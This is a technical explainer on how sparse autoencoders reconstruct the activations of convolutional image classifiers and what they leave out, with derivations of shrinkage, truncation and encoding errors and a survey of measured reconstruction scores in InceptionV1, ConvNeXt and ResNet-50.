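# What sparse dictionaries miss in the activations of convolutional networks

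## How a sparse dictionary is fitted to a convolutional network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called its dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because single units often respond to several unrelated things, and the directions an SAE learns are often easier to interpret. However, the network may depend on information that the approximation leaves out. Most SAE research concerns language models. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, have received much less attention, and the shape of their activations raises additional problems.

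### Feature maps and positions

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over an image, or over the previous layer's output, and each filter computes one number at each position. The result is a feature map, a grid with one activation vector at each position. Each coordinate of the vector is a channel, computed by the same filter at every position. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a typical case, the convolutional classifier ConvNeXt-Tiny, fine-tuned to recognise aircraft. The network's last feature map has 7 × 7 positions and 768 channels, so one photograph yields 49 vectors of 768 numbers.

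Most convolutional networks apply a ReLU between layers, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, splits many of its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, then joins their channels. A ResNet is divided into stages. The grid resolution is constant within a stage, and each new stage has a coarser grid and more channels. ResNet-18, a small ResNet, has four stages with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained SAEs on the output of all four stages, though the widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50. A ResNet also has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. These are unrelated to the unexplained residual, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

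The usual SAE ignores each activation vector's position in the grid. Sharma cut each feature map into its 49 vectors and trained on them as separate samples, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, took ten positions from every training image and shuffled them together. This is reasonable because the network applies the same filters at every position, so a direction in channel space should mean much the same in a corner of the image as in the centre, and one dictionary can serve the whole grid. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) fits SAEs to small convolutional networks and to ResNet-18, and sums each latent's activity over positions before counting features, because an edge detector that fires all over an image is still one feature. Because the SAE ignores position, it cannot use the dependence between neighbouring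 patches of a photograph.

An SAE applied separately at each position is a convolutional network whose encoder uses 1×1 filters, which read all the channels at one position and nothing from its neighbours. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to an encoder with K × K filters, which reduces to the standard SAE encoder at K = 1 and includes surrounding positions when K is larger. The paper tests the wider version on a vision transformer, an image network that relies on attention instead of convolution. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks through SAE latents, instead uses the 512 numbers that remain in ResNet-18 after average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean over all positions. An SAE trained on these numbers gets no information about where in the image anything was.

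### Why researchers want more latents than channels

A dictionary with one independent direction per channel could reconstruct every activation perfectly if all its latents were free to take any value. Researchers make dictionaries several times larger because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a toy network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Such directions overlap, so a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as features seldom occur together, and a ReLU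 can filter out small amounts. In a convolutional network the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which encourages features to line up with channels, whereas superposition discourages this alignment. A channel that responds to several things suggests superposition but doesn't prove it. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, orthogonal feature directions produce the same symptom if they are rotated away from the channel axes. Their stricter definition requires overlapping directions and a single decoder that can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

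### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the activation vector at one position, with C channels, and let z be the SAE's code, with M latents. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study of language models, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

E is an M × C matrix and D is a C × M matrix. The columns of D are the dictionary directions d₁ to d_M, so in the second line the reconstruction x̂ is b plus the sum of these directions weighted by the latents. The vector b is an offset common to all activations, and e holds one threshold per latent. Bereska and colleagues instead use the same matrix for encoding and decoding and leave out b, while Sharma subtracts the mean activation beforehand.

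The expansion factor is M/C, the number of latents divided by the number of channels. Bereska and colleagues used a factor of 4, Gorton and Lewis used 8, and Sharma used about 10.7 (8,192 latents for 768 channels). A latent fires on an activation vector when its value is above zero, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire per vector. On ordinary images, Gorton and Lewis measured an L0 of about 33 in ResNet-18's first stage and 126 in its last.

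The last term of the loss, the L1 penalty, makes the code sparse. It adds the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss, so a latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. The experimenter has to find a good value of λ by trial, and values are hard to compare between studies. Bereska and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and Sharma to 0.01, but Sharma averages both terms over their coordinates, whereas the formula above sums them. If the averages run over all coordinates, as is usual, Sharma's equivalent value is 0.01 × 768 / 8,192, or about 0.0009. The scale of the activations also differs between the two studies. The penalty also pulls every positive latent towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large, a side effect that Gao and colleagues stress.

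TopK avoids both problems. The encoder computes E(x − b), keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. The experimenter therefore chooses L0 directly. On a feature map, TopK selects latents separately at each position, as Zhou and colleagues specify, so a patch of empty sky is allowed k latents, the same as a patch full of landing gear, whereas an L1 penalty lets the number vary with the content.

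Explained variance, or R², measures the quality of the reconstruction. It is one minus the ratio of the summed squared size of the residuals to the summed squared distance of the activations from their mean. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. R² should be reported with L0 because, as Gao and colleagues note, reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of activation dimensions. R² also measures only how well the activations are reconstructed. Shi and colleagues define a different R² for how well each feature's own values are recovered. This is closer to what an interpreter wants, but it requires knowing the features in advance, and those of a trained network are unknown.

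### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three channels with mean activation (1, 1, 1), and the SAE has four latents, giving an expansion factor of 4/3. The offset b equals the mean, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and TopK keeps two latents. If the activation at one position is (2, 4, 3), subtracting b leaves (1, 3, 2). The encoder then takes the dot product of this vector with each direction.

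| Latent | Direction | Encoder value | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Latents 2 and 4 fire, so the decoder adds 3.0 × (0, 1, 0) and 2.2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the offset and returns (2.32, 4, 2.76). The residual is (2, 4, 3) minus this reconstruction, or (−0.32, 0, 0.24), with a squared length of 0.16. The activation's squared distance from the mean is 1 + 9 + 4 = 14. The explained variance for this vector is therefore 1 − 0.16/14, or about 0.989.

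Latents 1, 2 and 3, with values 1, 3 and 2, would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the SAE can use only two latents. No other pair does better than the one that fired. If the network's real features lie along channels 1 and 3, the SAE has replaced those two features with one blend, and a reader can't tell this from the score of 0.989.

Now add a second, nearly inactive position with the activation (1, 1, 0.6). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0, −0.4), every encoder value is zero or negative, and no latent fires. The SAE therefore returns only the mean and misses how this position differs from it. Yet the explained variance over both positions is 1 − 0.32/14.16, still about 0.977, because the strongly active position accounts for most of the total variance. Real feature maps contain many such nearly inactive positions. Gorton reports that most positions in InceptionV1 produce only small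 activations, for example on backgrounds.

### Four kinds of omission

The most direct loss is the variance that the SAE does not reconstruct. Sharma's SAE reached an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images, which leaves 0.22% in the residual. Whether this residual matters depends on how later layers use it. The substitution test checks this by replacing the true activation with the reconstruction and measuring how much the network's output changes.

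A dictionary can also waste its latents. A dead latent doesn't fire on any of a large number of inputs, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 8 and half its latents dead effectively has a factor of 4. A dense latent fires on a large share of inputs. It may greatly improve the reconstruction, but its firing gives little information about any particular image.

A dictionary can also reconstruct well and use all its latents but divide the activations into features differently from the network. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one as the dictionary grows, so no single latent stands for the feature the network uses. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations even when this happens. Bereska and colleagues, who count features through SAE latents, list splitting among their method's failure modes because it inflates the count. Merging, as in the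 worked example, lowers the count.

The fourth omission arises because the SAE receives only one position of one layer. Sharma's blurring experiment gives some idea of how widely an image classifier's evidence can spread. For eight hand-picked latents, blurring the patch where the latent fired most strongly lowered the correct class's logit, the raw score behind its probability, by an average of 0.48. Blurring the surrounding 3 × 3 block of patches instead lowered the logit by 4.50 and changed the predicted class in 22% of cases, against 1.5% for the single patch. Some of the increase is due to the larger area, but blurring a 3 × 3 block elsewhere in the same image lowered the logit by only 1.07. Suppressing the latent at all 49 positions lowered it by 0.098. The evidence therefore extends well past the patch where a latent fires most strongly, and the latent alone carries little of it.

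The latent's own value fell about five times as far under the larger blur as under the smaller one, so the SAE still captured some information from neighbouring positions, which earlier layers had already mixed into the vector it encoded. Ignoring the grid does not in itself damage the reconstruction, because an SAE that restored every vector exactly would restore the whole feature map, including its arrangement. But the dictionary does not describe combinations of features across positions. If the network recognises a biplane by struts at one position and a second wing at another, the dictionary has an entry for each part and none for the combination. The same holds for a feature that forms over several layers, or across the branches of an Inception layer when the SAE covers only one branch, as in Gorton's later layers. Explained variance cannot measure this gap, and a wider dictionary for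 the same single position does not close it. Researchers have to change the SAE's input, for instance with a K × K encoder or with a crosscoder, whose latents reconstruct activations from several layers, models or transformed inputs together.

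## Derivations: why a sparse code leaves something out

Small worked cases show how an SAE loses information even when it is trained as well as possible. They rest on assumptions that hold only roughly in practice, such as equally strong features or perpendicular feature directions. Under such assumptions, a derivation can prove that some loss is unavoidable and show how the loss changes with the penalty, L0 or the number of latents. It can't give the size of the loss in a trained network, because that depends on how strong the network's unknown features are and how much their directions overlap. In all cases below, dictionary directions have length 1.

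### Shrinkage from the L1 penalty

Suppose one feature is active with strength a, and a latent points exactly along it. If the latent takes the value z, the squared error is (a − z)² and the penalty is λz, so training minimises:

(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

The derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the best z is zero. With λ = 0.2, the SAE encodes a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and a feature of strength 0.1 as 0.

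Shrinkage adds the same squared error, λ²/4 (0.01 here), to every feature that remains in the code. That is 1% of the squared size of a feature of strength 1, but 25% for a feature of strength 0.2. The relative error is therefore largest for weak features, and a faint one can disappear from most of a feature map.

The penalty can't simply be removed, because it makes the code sparse. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes an encoder in which one set of parameters determines whether a latent fires and another determines its value. The penalty acts, as far as possible, only on the first set.

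Shrinkage can also be measured without knowing the true features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses a number γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the smallest squared error. If a latent's value is 0.9 when it should be 1, γ is 0.9. For SAEs on language models trained on board-game records, the paper reports a γ of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) applies a more direct test proposed by Gao and colleagues. The test fixes the dictionary and the set of latents that fired on held-out activations, then refits only the latents' values. For an L1 SAE, refitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK SAE, which has no penalty, refitting reduced the error somewhat but left the average value unchanged.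 Most of the L1 SAE's error therefore came from how strongly its latents fired, rather than from which ones fired.

### Truncation when too few latents may fire

TopK instead loses information by discarding all but the k strongest features. If 40 equally strong features with perpendicular directions are active at one position and k = 32, the SAE drops eight of them, which leaves a fifth of the activation's squared norm in the residual. Equal strengths are the worst case. If the strengths fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the eight weakest features account for only about 0.4% of the squared norm.

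On a feature map, the loss also depends on how unevenly features are spread over positions. If one position has 8 active features and another has 40, all equally strong, and k is set to the average of 24, the second position loses 16 features, which is a third of the total squared size across both positions. The first position has 16 more latents available than active features. BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activation vectors, could use 8 latents at the first position and 40 at the second and lose nothing.

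These figures assume a dictionary with one latent per feature. Training doesn't keep to such a dictionary if k is too small, because blended directions reconstruct better. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proves this for two perpendicular features when only one latent may fire. If both features have strength 1 and latent 1 is turned by an angle θ towards feature 2, the squared error rises from 0 to sin²θ when feature 1 occurs alone and falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ when both features occur. At θ = 6° the increase is 0.011 and the decrease is 0.208, so the turn lowers the average error unless feature 1 occurs alone more than 19 times as often as it occurs with feature 2. Even then a smaller turn would lower the average error, because for small angles the decrease is proportional to θ and the increase to θ². The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the error,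 and gradient descent moves away from it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this in a simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE reached 2.73 with latents that mixed features according to how often they occurred together. Features that tended to exclude each other appeared in each other's latents with a negative sign. Truncation therefore leaves out some variance and also merges features. If a texture and a colour often occur at the same position of a feature map, an SAE with too small a k is likely to partly merge them.

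### One-pass encoding and overlapping directions

An SAE's encoder computes all the latents' values in parallel from the whole activation vector. This works well if the latents' directions are nearly perpendicular. If the directions overlap, a latent also responds to activity that its neighbours already represent, and the decoder adds the same activity twice.

In the four-latent dictionary from the earlier worked example, only latents 3 and 4 have a large overlap. Suppose the activation minus the mean is (0.5, 0, 3), which is 0.5 times latent 1's direction plus 3 times latent 3's.

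| Latent | Direction | One-pass value | Value after removing latent 3's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.7 | 0.3 |

With k = 2, TopK keeps latents 3 and 4. The reconstruction is (1.62, 0, 5.16), which overshoots the activation and has a squared error of 5.92, or 64% of the activation's squared size. TopK gives latent 4 a value of 2.7 even though its feature is absent, and sets latent 1 to zero even though its feature is present.

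Training the encoder with different weights from the decoder helps to some extent, since latent 4 could then ignore latent 3's direction. But the directions of latents 1, 3 and 4 lie in one plane, so latent 4 would then respond more strongly to latent 1's direction, at 1.67 instead of 0.6. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes more features than channels, at least two features that can be active together, and enough channels for an exhaustive search to find the correct code. Even then, no encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity gives the correct code for every sparse combination. The linear map takes only C channel values as input, so its outputs for the M latents always lie in a C-dimensional subspace, which is too restricted to match all the correct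 codes. The theorem covers every possible sparse combination, so an encoder may still do well on the combinations that a particular network produces.

Matching pursuit avoids the double counting by choosing latents one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, build it into an SAE as follows:

1. Subtract the offset b from the activation and call the result the residual.
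2. Take the dot product of the residual with every dictionary direction, and pick the latent with the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the latent's value, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Return to step 2 with the new residual, until the allowed number of steps is used up.

In the example, the procedure first picks latent 3 with a value of 3, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0). Latent 4's dot product drops from 2.7 to 0.3, as the last column of the table shows, so the procedure next picks latent 1 with a value of 0.5, which leaves zero. Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen dot product, here from 9.25 to 0.25 and then to 0, so an extra step cannot make the reconstruction worse.

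Matching pursuit can still select the wrong latents, because it never revises a selection. For the centred activation (1, 3, 2) in the earlier worked example, it selects latents 2 and 4, as TopK did, and then latent 3. The residual is then (−0.32, 0, 0). No dictionary direction has a positive dot product with this residual, so the procedure stops short of the exact reconstruction that latents 1, 2 and 3 allow. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the method is greedy and may be brittle under extreme noise. It reports higher explained variance than other SAEs at comparable sparsity on four vision transformers, so the gain from better encoding seems to outweigh this weakness on those models.

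Overlap can also hide features without leaving any residual. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features share two channels, and two of them have opposite directions. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), because the opposite features nearly cancel. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation perfectly. The activation doesn't contain enough information for any encoder to reliably recover the original strengths, because true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation.

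Their other example places three directions 120° apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. One-pass encoding activates only one latent, at 0.3, and leaves a quarter of the activation's squared norm in the residual. The encoder causes this error, because values of 0.4 and 0.2 on two latents would reconstruct the activation exactly. Matching pursuit approaches these values, and each further step cuts the squared error to a quarter of what it was. But even the exact code doesn't recover the true strengths. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where two features almost never occur together.

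### A continuous feature on a circle

So far we have assumed that each feature has one direction and varies only in strength. Some features also vary continuously in another property. For example, a curve in an image can have any orientation, and a network can represent that orientation as a position on a circle in a plane, so that similar orientations have similar activations.

Suppose the activation lies on a circle of radius 1, n latents point in evenly spaced directions around it, and only the nearest one fires. If the activation is at an angle φ from that latent's direction, the best value for the latent is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. The angle is never more than π/n, and if all orientations are equally common, the average lost share is:

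1/2 − sin(2π/n)/(4π/n)

The loss is about 5% for n = 8, 1.3% for 16 and 0.3% for 32. For large n it is close to π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of latents cuts the loss to about a quarter. At large n, however, the SAE splits a single continuous feature into dozens of latents, each for a narrow band of orientations.

The reconstruction error depends on allowing only one latent to fire. If two may fire, four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, one in each direction along the plane's two axes. More latents still lower the L1 penalty, because the latents on either side of the activation can reconstruct it exactly with values whose sum averages about 1.27 for n = 4, 1.05 for n = 8 and 1.01 for n = 16. An L1 SAE can therefore reduce its training loss by adding latents even when the reconstruction is already perfect.

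### When extra latents go to waste

A wider dictionary can use its additional latents to represent new features or to divide continuous ones more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat this as an allocation problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A "feature manifold" is their term for a feature that varies continuously, like the circle. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has nᵢ latents, the total loss is the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ), where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. Training then amounts to distributing N latents among the features to minimize this sum.

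For features that are simply present or absent, one latent is enough. The best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and every extra latent finds a new one. For continuous features the loss falls gradually with n, and the outcome depends on two rates:

- α describes how quickly features become rarer. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α).
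- β describes how quickly extra latents improve a continuous feature, with L(n) proportional to n^−β.

When latents are allocated optimally, adding one more to any feature would reduce the loss by the same amount. If β is larger than α, the continuous features soon have enough latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the common features keep absorbing latents, and the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so using ten times as many latents increases the number of features found only fivefold. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was continuous, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

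A circle alone is unlikely to cause this, because its error with n latents falls as 1/n², a β of 2. Features with more continuous dimensions are harder to cover. With m dimensions, the spacing between latents shrinks as n^(−1/m) and the squared error as n^(−2/m). For spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05. The sparsity penalty, which never falls to zero however many latents there are, probably explains part of this slow decline.

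The value of α is even less certain. The paper estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 from how latent frequencies fall off in SAEs for Gemma, a language model. But the measured slopes, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1 + α) in the paper's formula, which would make α negative and rule out the wasteful regime. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the underlying features.

A stronger reason to doubt the wasteful regime is that features vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre range from 0.5 to 2, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The encoder's fixed thresholds may explain this. With eight latents on a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.92 makes each latent fire within 22.5° of its direction. At a strength of 2, each fires within 62°, so several overlap, and at 0.5 none fires.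 Curves in photographs differ in contrast, so varying strength is the more realistic case for a convolutional network. But the tests used ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, both of which have thresholds. TopK compares latents only with one another, so varying strength would not disrupt its division of the circle in this way.

Michaud and colleagues also examined an SAE with 7,680 latents and an expansion factor of 16 on a layer of InceptionV1. A meaningful fraction of the latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. This could mean that the latents finely cover a continuous feature, or that some are duplicates. Two identical latents at 0.5 give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty as one latent at 1, so the loss does not penalize the duplication. Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in.

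Trained SAEs may also divide continuous features less neatly than in the circle calculation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained TopK SAEs on synthetic mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. When k was small, unrelated groups of latents covered different pieces of a shape. At a middle value, a small fixed group spanned the whole shape, like the four latents that reconstruct a circle exactly. When k was large, many redundant latents fired at every point, which they call dilution. SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B were also diluted. In that state, no single latent covers even a clean section of the shape, so interpreters would have to study groups of latents together.

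### How a convolution adds up the errors

The next layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions, so the residuals at those positions combine too. Consider a 3 × 3 filter that adds up one channel with a weight of 1 at each of nine positions, and suppose each position has a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the typical output error is √9 = 3. If they are identical, it is 9. In general, if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the output error is:

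3√(1 + 8ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 4.0, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 6.7. Explained variance is the same in all these cases because it is computed from the squared error at each position separately.

Whether correlation between errors increases the output error also depends on the filter. If an edge filter has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, identical errors cancel completely, while independent ones give an output error of √6, or about 2.4. Errors can also cancel across channels, because a filter multiplies each channel's error by a weight and adds the results. Even a large residual has no effect if these weighted errors add up to zero, and a residual of any given size has the most effect when it is proportional to the filter's weights.

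Shrinkage is especially harmful to filters that add up positions, because its errors all have the same sign. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.1 at all nine positions disappears, and the output falls by 0.9. Losing this faint feature adds only 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the squared error, while a single error of 0.9 at one position would change the output by the same amount but add 0.81. Average pooling over a 7 × 7 grid likewise leaves a shared error unchanged, while reducing independent errors sevenfold.

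Errors at neighbouring positions are likely to be correlated. The usual SAE ignores position, so identical vectors have identical errors, and similar vectors often have similar ones. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that neighbouring activations are similar in DINOv2, a vision transformer. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image did. They also prove that shuffling the positions of an image doesn't change the usual SAE loss. Training therefore cannot favour errors that cancel between neighbours over errors that add up. Neighbouring activations should be similar in convolutional networks too, since neighbouring positions read overlapping parts of the image, but the correlation between their errors has to be measured in each layer.

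### Separating the causes in a trained network

A trained SAE's residual combines all these losses, but researchers can separate some of them by changing one part at a time. Refitting the values of the active latents isolates the loss from shrinkage. Searching for the best latents with the same dictionary and L0 shows how much error the encoder adds. The remaining error comes from the limit on L0 or from the dictionary itself.

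On synthetic data, where the true features are known, the dictionary appears to matter more than the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues found that optimising the code separately for each input recovered features best when they supplied the true dictionary. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, this method did about as well as the ordinary encoder. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, reached the same conclusion with up to 10,000 features. Replacing the encoder with an iterative search did not meaningfully improve recovery, because many of the learned directions were wrong. With the true dictionary, the same search gave about 97% accuracy on a classification task, even for combinations of features absent from training. A better encoder can therefore reduce the residual without bringing the latents closer to the network's features.

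Separating the effect of the dictionary from that of the limit on L0 is harder, because the dictionary adapts to that limit during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE while raising its L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11, and many latents still ended up wrong. Raising k only after training doesn't isolate the effect of truncation either. In tests on DINOv2, *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that TopK SAEs can reconstruct worse when more latents fire than in training.

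## Measurements of reconstruction error

Few figures for reconstruction error in convolutional networks have been published, although measuring it requires only the activations and the SAE's output. Only one study in this section gives an explained variance for a convolutional feature map, and it omits the L0 needed to interpret that value. The others plot errors without listing values, use older dictionary methods, or report no error.

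### InceptionV1

Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1. The channel counts below follow from the network's architecture.

| Layer | Channels encoded | Expansion factor | Latents | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a, 3 × 3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
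| mixed3b, 5 × 5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Gorton encoded only one branch of each mixed layer to save computation, reasoning that a feature probably stays in the branch whose filter size suits it best. This leaves out half of mixed3a's 256 channels and four fifths of mixed3b's 480, so an error score for these two SAEs would not cover those channels.

Training used about 5 billion activation vectors. Gorton sampled ten positions per image with probability proportional to the size of their activation, so that the SAE would not train mostly on backgrounds with little activation. A position with ten times the activation was therefore sampled ten times as often. At the same relative error, its squared error was also a hundred times as large, so it contributed a thousand times as much to the reconstruction loss.

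The paper reports neither reconstruction error nor L0, so it is unknown how much of InceptionV1's activity its SAEs leave out. Its evidence for the SAEs is that their latents are interpretable. Some respond to curve orientations that no single channel detects, and a stronger penalty helped separate two curves that one channel had combined.

### How preparing the activations changes the score

Even a published score would depend on which positions it covered and how the experimenter scaled the activations. Suppose a layer has two channels and an image has ten positions. Channel 1 is 2 at the eight background positions and 12 at the two object positions. Channel 2 is 0 at half of the positions in each group and 2 at the other half. The SAE reconstructs channel 1 perfectly but always returns the mean of 1 for channel 2, so the squared error is 1 at every position, or 10 in total.

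Channel 1 has a mean of 4, so its summed squared distance from the mean is 8 × 2² + 2 × 8² = 160. Channel 2 adds 10 × 1² = 10. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 10/170, or 0.941. Other ways of preparing the same data give different scores for the same SAE output:

| Calculation | Squared error | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions, measured from the mean | 10 | 170 | 0.941 |
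| All positions, measured from zero | 10 | 340 | 0.971 |
| Positions drawn in proportion to activation size, measured from their mean | 1 per draw | 25.7 per draw | 0.961 |
| All positions, each channel divided by its standard deviation | 10 | 20 | 0.500 |

Measuring from zero raises the score because the denominator includes the activations' constant offset. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0.5 instead of 0. Drawing positions by size also raises the score, because the two object positions make up 56% of the draws and account for most of the variance that the SAE explains. Standardising, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, gives both channels equal weight. The score then drops to 0.5, since the SAE reconstructs one channel and misses the other.

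The score of 0.941 comes entirely from distinguishing the object from the background. Within the background, channel 1 is constant and the SAE captures none of the variation in the other channels, so the score there is 0.

These choices also affect what an SAE learns. After centring, the SAE needs no latents to represent the constant offset, although a decoder with its own offset b also makes them unnecessary. After standardising, the same relative error adds as much to the loss in a low-variance channel as in a high-variance one, so training favours representing low-variance channels more than it did before. But this also gives more weight to low-variance channels that contain mostly noise.

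Standardising single channels does not solve the problem when many channels vary together along one dominant direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained share of the variance accordingly. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, then:

unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

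SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In the example, channel 1 holds 160/170 of the variance and the SAE misses all the rest, which again gives a score of 0.941. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w, was about 0.999. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but did not explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

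In language models, the dominant direction comes from a few extremely large activations, often at the first word of a text. Convolutional networks have no equivalent of a first word, but they might have dominant directions for other reasons. Researchers could check this by reporting the share of each layer's variance that lies along its first principal component, the direction in which its activations vary most.

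### ConvNeXt on aircraft photographs

Sharma cropped 10,000 photographs to the aircraft and trained the SAE on 80% of them, making 100 passes over about 392,000 activation vectors. The SAE's explained variance was 0.9978, measured on activations that Sharma centred but did not standardise, so channels with a large variance affect it most, as channel 1 does in the example.

The paper does not report L0, which can't be inferred from the penalty weight alone because it also depends on the scale of the activations. The score would be impressive if 20 of the 8,192 latents fired on each vector, but unremarkable if several hundred did.

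Even with a low L0, the score might reflect the layer more than the SAE. The classifier sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy, and classifiers tend to cluster their late activations by class. The centres of 70 clusters span at most 69 dimensions once their mean is subtracted. If most of the variance lies between clusters, a simple method could explain most of it with a few dozen directions. Three of Sharma's eight hand-picked latents are consistent with this, as each one's 50 strongest patches all came from a single aircraft family. These latents may not be typical, though.

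Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, would be a useful baseline. If PCA explained nearly as much variance using a number of directions equal to the SAE's L0, we could learn little about the SAE from its high score. Delisle and Tan ran this comparison on language models, with 64 directions for each method. The SAEs did better than PCA, but still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

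A dominant direction could also make Sharma's residual more serious than it looks. If one direction held half of ConvNeXt's variance and the SAE reconstructed it perfectly, the overall loss of 0.22% would be 0.44% of the remaining variance, or 22% if that direction held 99%.

### Error against sparsity

A curve of error against L0 is more informative than a single score because it shows how much each additional latent contributes. Results from older dictionary methods give a rough version of this curve for ResNet-50. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on a late layer, with a separate dictionary for each of ten ImageNet classes. The reported sparsity implies that each dictionary had 20 directions.

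- K-means replaces each activation with the nearest cluster centre, so it uses one direction at a time. Its relative error was 0.66.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) adds up positive amounts of positive directions. It used about 11 of the 20 on average, with an error of 0.57.
- PCA uses all 20, and its error was 0.54.

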